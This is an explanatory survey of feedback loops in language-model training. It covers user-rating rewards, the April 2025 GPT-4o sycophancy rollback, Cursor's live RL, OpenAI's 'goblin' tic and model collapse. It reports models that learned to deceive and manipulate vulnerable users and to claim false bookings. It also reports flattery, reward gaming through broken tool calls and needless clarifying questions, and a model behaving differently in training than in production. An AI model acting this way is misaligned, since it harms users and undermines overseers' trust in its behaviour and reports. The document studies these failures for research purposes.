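The best-known experimental warning about rewarding user approval used models that are now long obsolete. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from simulated users. In most scenarios, the same model also played the users. According to the team's summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the simulated user rated each response on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated especially good and bad ratings as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, trained on them, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle. The experiment contains a complete loop because its data is on-policy, although the users' rating rule never changed.

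There were four scenarios, and the model learned a different kind of misconduct in each:

- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to use drugs, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks and nudged them towards it.
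- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.

At first every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, so harmful behaviour could win their approval. The team then made the therapy scenario more realistic by reducing the share of exploitable users, eventually to 2%. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and harmed them while treating the rest properly. The backgrounds initially described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that cue. A model that misbehaves with only 2% of its users looks fine in most samples of its conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

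Two remedies mostly failed. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, and in the booking scenario it stopped the false claims that bookings had succeeded. However, the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. In the therapy and political scenarios, the model learned plainly harmful behaviour from borderline examples that had passed the filter.

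The experiment shows what a model can learn to do when optimised on exploitable feedback, but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. Williams and colleagues call the scenario about harmful decisions unrealistic. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users are exploitable, which is plausible, but they had no real users to test this on.

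### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, GPT-4o did become more sycophantic after OpenAI had added user ratings to the reward. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal and 0.5 lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the frank answer scores 0.22 higher overall.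 If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called all this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

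The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline tests, which use fixed prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

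User approval was thus used twice, as a reward during training and as the reason for the release. An A/B test that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained to win approval, because the test and the training can go wrong in the same way.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

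The update completed all four links of a loop once, but the case doesn't show how much of the new behaviour came from the ratings, because neither of OpenAI's posts reports a test of the same update without them. Some of the behaviour may also predate the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes a wave of emails to company leaders in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The loop didn't run a second time because OpenAI rolled back the update before users' ratings of the flattering version could train another one. The simulation had predicted that the model would single out vulnerable users, but OpenAI's posts contain no evidence that it did.

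The incident contains a second, better-documented loop. The new model's answers drew reactions, staff saw them, and within days they changed what ChatGPT said. Unlike in the first loop, people interpreted the feedback before acting on it, and it reduced sycophancy.

Research on other models doesn't settle how much preference training generally increases sycophancy. PRISM-X found that preference tuning raised it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including signs of sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, a finding that did not replicate in OpenAI's base models. It attributes the conflict partly to how sycophancy is measured. Researchers often count how many answers a model changes when a user objects, but that number depends on both how far the objection moves the model and how firmly the model initially held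 its answer, and later training mostly affects the firmness.

### What user feedback is worth

If ratings carry such risks, developers need to know what they would lose by ignoring them. Liu and colleagues studied user feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in a conversation, but most of it was negative and praise was rare. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and praised it for complying.

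They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Simply encouraging responses that users had praised and discouraging those they had complained about gave mixed results. After training on WildChat data, Mistral's score on WildBench, a test built from long, demanding real requests, rose from −19.0 to 11.7, while Vicuna's fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

In a more careful method, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer using the user's complaint, and the small models were trained on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 with this method, compared with 6.38 when trained on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaints. On WildBench, however, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, and the 23.4 was lower than its score before training.

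Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the pessimistic reading in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without the criticism. Including the criticism raised the share of revisions that resolved the user's problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. They then asked a stronger model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. It chose that revision only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Elsewhere in the study, models used as judges tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance.

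This objection is serious because Liu and colleagues relied on model judges throughout. It could also explain why their results were worse on WildBench, if judges are least reliable on hard questions. But the new study also has weaknesses. It measures revisions of single answers and involves no training. Its judge used the criticism as the standard for whether a problem was solved, which favours revisions written with that criticism in view. On the real conversations, human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge's verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

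The two papers also conflict less than they appear to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded all praise, and they discarded about half of the complaints because these expressed personal wishes that shouldn't apply to everyone. They found specific criticism valuable. In a further test with planted errors, telling Gemini exactly how to fix the answer raised its success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. Telling it only that something was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the rate to 89.7%. A thumbs-down therefore carries some information about errors, but much less than specific criticism does, and neither paper provides evidence for training on praise. Settling the remaining questions would take a training experiment graded by people or by tests with known answers.

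### Whether later models flatter less

After the incident, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but its next large measurement was of a different remedy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, sycophancy fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

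A fall of that size in live traffic is good evidence that a released model flattered less. It's weaker evidence about the cause, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways and the card's account of sycophancy doesn't mention what happened to the thumbs signal. Training directly against a sycophancy score could also teach a model to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises. User reactions still have a role in the product, since GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, is trained continuously on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer.

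Replacing users with automated judges doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a language model as judge, using grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model had written the instructions without any mention of sycophancy, yet the ones for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

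In October 2026 they also reported tests of 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on messages written to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so low sycophancy was achievable by then but far from universal. Adding a short user profile before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, so these aren't rates in deployment, but the results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory. The profile had this effect without any new ratings or retraining, so a better reward signal would reduce it only if it also trained models not to agree more when given information about the user.

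## Retraining every few hours or every night

Meta's trial with heart reactions completed the loop once, but some products now complete it every day or several times a day. At the coding tool Cursor, programmers' reactions to one version can help train the next within two hours. Cursor is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but its published results use the old name.

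### What a shorter interval changes

The main reason to retrain often is to keep the data on-policy, which means training each version on its own outputs. Each step of reinforcement learning uses a sample of scored outputs to estimate which small change to the weights would raise the average score. After that change, the sample is from the previous model, so the next estimate based on it is slightly off. The error grows with each further step on old data. The developer has to release the new version to get a fresh sample from real use.

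*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To measure the value of fresh data, the team trained two copies of one model, one using prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other using prompts from older versions' traffic. In an A/B test, people who used the characters engaged with them 10.6% more when they had the copy trained with fresh prompts.

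Meta's reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators' preferences in 61% of live test chats from that period. On the next three batches, which ran to December, it agreed 50% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) varied the retraining interval directly, using a large reward model in place of human raters. Updating a small model after every 64 ratings, or retraining it after every 25,600, worked much better than training it once at the end. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 ratings to match a single round of training on 200,000. That method also chose which pairs of answers to have rated, so frequency explains only part of the gain. The same reward model also scored the final models, so the experiment can't show whether they had learned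 to give answers that score well but that people would dislike.

Frequent updates also give errors more chances to compound. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods of continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal. In Hardt's recursion, drift depends on the number of rounds, and ten five-hour rounds take about two days. A live system takes a small step at each update instead of retraining fully, so real drift should be slower. Even so, OpenAI took three days to respond to GPT-4o's flattery, which is long enough for 14 five-hour updates.

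A short interval also leaves less time for review. Meta compares each new character model with the last, has a red team (people who try to make it misbehave) examine it, and runs a seven-day A/B test. A developer that updated its model every five hours would release 33 versions in that week, so it would have to rely on automated tests before release and monitoring afterwards. If a version affected its users slowly, many later versions would have replaced it before the effect showed.

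### Cursor's live training

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

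0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes leave the number of accepted suggestions almost the same. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. The number of rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. So the training seems to have reduced interruptions without adding much accepted code. Fewer interruptions are still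 useful to a programmer, but the acceptance rate alone makes the improvement look larger.

Cursor releases a new checkpoint of Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from use of the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs automated tests on the new version, and deploys it if the tests show no significant regression. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait for a response) fell by 10.3%.

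Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives no sample size, test length or margin of error, so its figures are modest evidence that live training helped. It also doesn't compare five-hour updates with weekly ones, so the figures don't show how much the frequency of the updates contributed.

The company also describes two unwanted habits that the training produced:

- *Invalid tool calls.* Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.
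- *Needless clarifying questions.* Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. The model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

Both habits let the model avoid being scored. The simplified Tab reward also allows this by design, since showing nothing earns 0 and a poor suggestion loses points. If Composer were scored with those numbers, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would be worth −0.05 on average, so asking a question, worth 0, would score higher. Users often want Tab to hold back, but a programmer who has asked Composer for a change usually wants it made.

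### Daily updates at Taobao

The Chinese shopping platform Taobao runs a similar loop once a day. *AIGQ* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that suggests search terms on the home page before a shopper has typed anything. Each day, the company uses the latest logs to retrain a separate model that predicts clicks. It then updates the language model by reinforcement learning, with the predicted clicks as part of the reward. Shoppers' clicks on today's suggestions therefore affect tomorrow's suggestions.

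In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller distribution shift between training and deployment. But shoppers' interests change from day to day whatever the system suggests, and the model may have been adapting to those changes or to reactions that its own suggestions had caused. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. One could separate them by also training a copy each day on clicks from shoppers who had seen another system's suggestions.

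### Nightly learning in simulation

None of these companies has published what happens when such a loop runs for a year without correction. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models and simulated users in 127 runs, some a year long. Each day, the model attempted 30 new tasks. A judge selected the attempts good enough to learn from, and the model trained on them overnight.

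Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Kongsilp tested the models regularly on 50 tasks they never trained on, scored from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared four judges with a model that never learned:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true result | 63.2 |
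| Stated verdict | Clear praise from the user, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self | The model's own assessment | 27.0 |
| Both | The model's own assessment, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| None | No learning | 14.2 |

A week earlier, on day 7, the self-judging models had scored much higher, averaging 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. Kongsilp then tested the "both" judge in five new year-long runs. Scores peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single run with the oracle still scored 61 on day 365.

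A short experiment would have missed this decline. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also trained models on feedback from simulated users, and every method it tested improved in both rounds. Kongsilp's self-judging models were also still improving after two nights.

Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction, and that the learning model couldn't alter. One version mistook polite thanks for approval. When the model failed to buy a shopper's loafers, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that attempt the top score. In three of the five runs with this judge, the model learned from one to three such failures and collapsed after the first night. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success,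 compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14.

Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. Kongsilp acknowledges this, and also that among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly distinguished good runs from bad ones.

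The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with the separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

The four good runs with the improved judge still declined over a longer period, falling to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more under the oracle. Kongsilp couldn't establish why they declined.

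WebShop is a narrow task, which limits what one can conclude about larger products. The models learned little there beyond completing a purchase, which they initially did on only 19% of test tasks, and a "collapsed" model had mostly stopped buying. A large coding agent has many more skills, and a handful of bad examples would be a tiny part of its training data. The experiment shows how a small error in the return path can ruin a model, but not how often this would happen at Cursor's scale.

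### Whether real users expose reward gaming

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward gaming riskier but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but in live use, people trying to get work done object when it fails them, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report.

Results from Meta's twelfth character model support this. On user traffic, Meta's reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50% to 65%. But engagement among users who chatted fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to use far more emojis, which Meta later reduced by changing its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data. There was also a warning on internal traffic, where the reward model scored the new version higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

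Another reason to distrust simulators is unrelated to rewards. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production.

Cursor's two examples are weaker support than they first appear. Both habits worked because the user's reaction never produced a penalty. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, and developers can monitor a simulator in a similar way. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such monitoring during training in simulated coding environments. Staff noticed the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to correct this. Cursor also kept this training close to on-policy by updating the model's weights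 even in the middle of a task, so fresh data don't always require live users.

The argument depends most on whether users can see the outcome. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation that records the result in a database the customer never sees. The improved judge correctly identified customers' thanks, but 80% of the attempts it accepted as lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%.

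Learning from the true result also lowered that model's overall score, to 13%, and with three runs each the gap between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference is clear on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. Models that learned from true results completed 35% of them at the end, compared with 2% for those that learned from customers' reactions. Before any training, the judge had found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks and only 6% of successful ones. This is probably partly because some of those tasks call for a refusal, and customers have little reason to thank an agent for turning them down.

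Programmers quickly notice code that doesn't run, so live users should catch a model that fakes a working program. They are much less likely to notice a security flaw, so an edit containing one can stay in the code for months and count as a success in Cursor's data.

Later feedback would help with such cases. *RLHS* (2025) notes that people who rate an interaction immediately are partly rating their own prediction of the outcome, which the model can influence. It shows theoretically that letting raters see the outcome first generally reduces misalignment. Cursor expects feedback to come later as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work instead of single edits. But waiting makes the data less on-policy. At the current pace, feedback that takes a day arrives about five checkpoints late, and a fault that surfaces after three months would come from a model more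 than 400 checkpoints old.

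## Model outputs reused as training data

A model's outputs can also become training text without anyone rating them. A developer may fine-tune on responses collected from its own models, or model-written web pages may enter the next pretraining corpus. A developer can search its own fine-tuning data when something looks wrong. Model-written text from the web is harder to trace because it comes from many companies' models, is mixed with human writing and is seldom labeled.

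### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit through several versions of the company's models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

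With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. In a second analysis, the words were concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included instructions to use playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

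The system prompt explained some of this, but the habit had grown from one version to the next, so staff suspected the training behind the personality. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked, though that figure doesn't indicate how much higher.

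Goblins also appeared in responses without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward didn't apply. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases could still differ greatly. For example, a rise from 1,000 to 3,000 mentions per 100,000 responses with the prompt would be proportionally the same as a rise from 10 to 30 without it.

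Finally, staff searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI concluded that a feedback loop had been at work, and its evidence is stronger for some steps than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favours creature words | Measured in the comparison of responses |
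| The model uses them more under the Nerdy prompt | Measured during training |
| The habit spreads to other prompts | Parallel rise measured, transfer inferred |
| Model-written examples carry the words into fine-tuning data | Words found in the data, but no count of how many examples a model wrote |
| These examples strengthen the habit | Inferred |

OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward, or without the affected examples, to test whether it would stop mentioning goblins. The account is still convincing about where the habit started, because the reward, the personality and the words are consistent with each other, but it gives much weaker evidence of how much the reuse of outputs added.

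After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less often. GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the personality. Withdrawing a personality removes its system prompt from the product but does not change the training data, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5's training may also have included the Nerdy reward, in which case reused examples explain only part of the increase.

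OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it resorted to instructing the model twice in the system prompt not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

The effects of a reward tied to one personality don't always spread this way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. When it was a playful persona, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others. Across four habits, those whose training prompts moved the model's internal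 state further from its default tended to spread less.

When the researchers first taught the playful persona to answer ordinary web text as the default assistant would, the gap fell from 62 points to 51 for goblins and from 26 to 6 for sycophancy. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, so they may be more prone to such leaks than a small model fine-tuned once. The comparison is loose, though, because the goblin experiment used supervised fine-tuning, while the habit in OpenAI's models began in reinforcement learning.

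### Model collapse

For text that returns through the web, the best-known prediction is model collapse, in which successive models trained on each other's output lose rare content and eventually degrade. The simplest cause is sampling. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a developer draws a sample of 10,000 phrases. The chance that the sample doesn't contain it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

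A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its data then gives the phrase a probability of zero. If the next generation learns only from this model's output, the phrase can't return. A phrase that survives can still be lost in the same way in any later generation, so the chance that the original phrase has vanished is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

Real language models give some probability to phrases they have never seen, so the loss is less absolute. They also make errors that don't come from sampling, so a larger sample doesn't fix them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best model available.

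Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with their *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their experiments with language models and simpler generative models, performance worsened over successive generations trained on model output. Like most early work on the subject, the paper focused on cases where new model-written data replace the old data.

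In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a reply that appeared before the *Nature* version, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that the web accumulates text instead of replacing it. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next model. Errors on real test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

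Accumulation also gives each new model more data, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore tested a training set that grew just as fast but contained only text written by the latest model. Errors still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped.

Their mathematical analysis of linear models shows why. The unit of error here is the amount added by the first round of fitting. If each round replaces the data, every round adds 1, for a total of 10 after ten rounds. If the training set grows but is entirely regenerated each time, round i adds about 1/i, so the total is 2.9 after ten rounds and keeps growing slowly. If all data stay in the pool, round i adds only about 1/i², because the newest batch is a small part of the pool and the earlier batches limit how far it can shift the fit. The total is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

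Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. The largest language model in the reply had 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "real" stories. The reply's image experiment was less reassuring, since errors rose slowly even with accumulation and generated faces lost details such as glasses. The lasting finding is that collapse depends on what happens to the older data.

### A fixed share of human text

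Developers also keep collecting new human writing. Hardt analyses this case with a recursion for the probability of the next word. Let P* be its probability in human text, P(t) its probability under the model in round t, and h the human share of each new training set. The rest of the set comes from the latest model. If training fits the data perfectly, the next model is

P(t+1) = h P* + (1 − h) P(t)

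Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P(t+1) − P* = (1 − h) (P(t) − P*)

Each round therefore multiplies the model's deviation from human text by 1 − h. This is the recursion for predictors with a feedback strength of 1 − h. That strength is below 1 whenever the training data includes any human text, so the deviation can't grow without bound.

Suppose people use "goblin" 10 times per million words and a model uses it 110 times. If each new model trains on 10% human text and 90% output from the previous model, the next two models use it 100 and 91 times. After 22 rounds the rate is about 20, which leaves a tenth of the initial excess over the human rate. If something in training, such as a misjudged reward, adds 5 mentions per million each round, the excess settles at 5/0.1 = 50 per million. Taori and Hashimoto's bound uses the same arithmetic.

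Hardt also proves that the deviation still shrinks towards zero when the human share falls over time, provided that the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the deviation is left after nine rounds. If the share instead halves every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), about 29% of the deviation never goes away.

Keeping all the old data greatly changes how fast a deviation shrinks. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reduce a deviation to a tenth of its original size. Its last column assumes that the starting pool is as large as one round's additions.

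| Human share of new text | Old data discarded | All old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | about 15 billion |
| 50% | 4 | about 126 |
| 76% | 2 | about 22 |

This result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two concern different errors. An archive that begins with human text preserves rare phrases that later models would lose, but it also preserves any model tics it already contains, and new human text can only dilute them. A developer who finds a habit like OpenAI's goblins has good reason to filter the old data instead of waiting for new text to correct it.

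The recursion leaves out sampling and training errors. Without any human text, it predicts that the model stays the same, but in the simulations the model got worse. Other theory that includes some of these errors predicts worse outcomes. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, find that collapse can be avoided only if the synthetic share stays below a certain maximum. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is much milder than collapse, but it would matter to a company that pays for ever larger training sets.

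Adding human text late may also fail to restore a model fully. In *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model on its own output and began adding human text after one, three, five or eight generations. None of the runs recovered its initial quality. Even in the best run, cross-perplexity, where higher is worse, ended at 2.3 times its starting value. The recursion predicts recovery only in the long run, so the experiment may have had too few generations, or errors that the recursion omits may have done lasting damage.

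### AI-written text in web crawls

How closely the web resembles these scenarios depends partly on how much of its text comes from models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to build pretraining corpora. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

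These figures depend on software that detects AI writing, which makes many mistakes. On pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, the main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues used those old pages to estimate false alarms, and labelled test collections to estimate how much AI text the detector misses. The corrected estimates are 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The correction is least reliable for languages other than English, where the detector caught only 36% of AI-written test passages.

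AI text was also spread unevenly across the web, appearing on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share was 27.5% among the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% among the most central. A corpus that favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore contain less AI text than the crawl.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, report a much lower figure. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. They used the same detector family and archive as Visokay and colleagues, but didn't correct for detector errors. Missed pages can't explain the whole difference. If the detector caught about 72% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, the corrected figure would still be only about 13%. The two teams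 also applied the detector differently. Bestvater and colleagues' version flagged only about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it ignored lighter traces of AI that Visokay and colleagues' version picked up. Visokay and colleagues also excluded very short pages.

AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these aren't typical of the web. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a count by the marketing firm Graphite in which AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and then stayed about level. Axios also cites a 2022 Europol report's estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated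 by 2026, which proved far too high.

### From the crawl to the model

Most simulations of model collapse trained each model on the unfiltered output of a single predecessor. Pretraining corpora instead include text from many models, much of which people chose or edited before publishing, as well as text from before chatbots existed. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, many of them older than ChatGPT. In a sample that large, a phrase with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is virtually certain to appear. Only much rarer material, such as a fact that appears on a handful of pages, is at risk of being lost through sampling.

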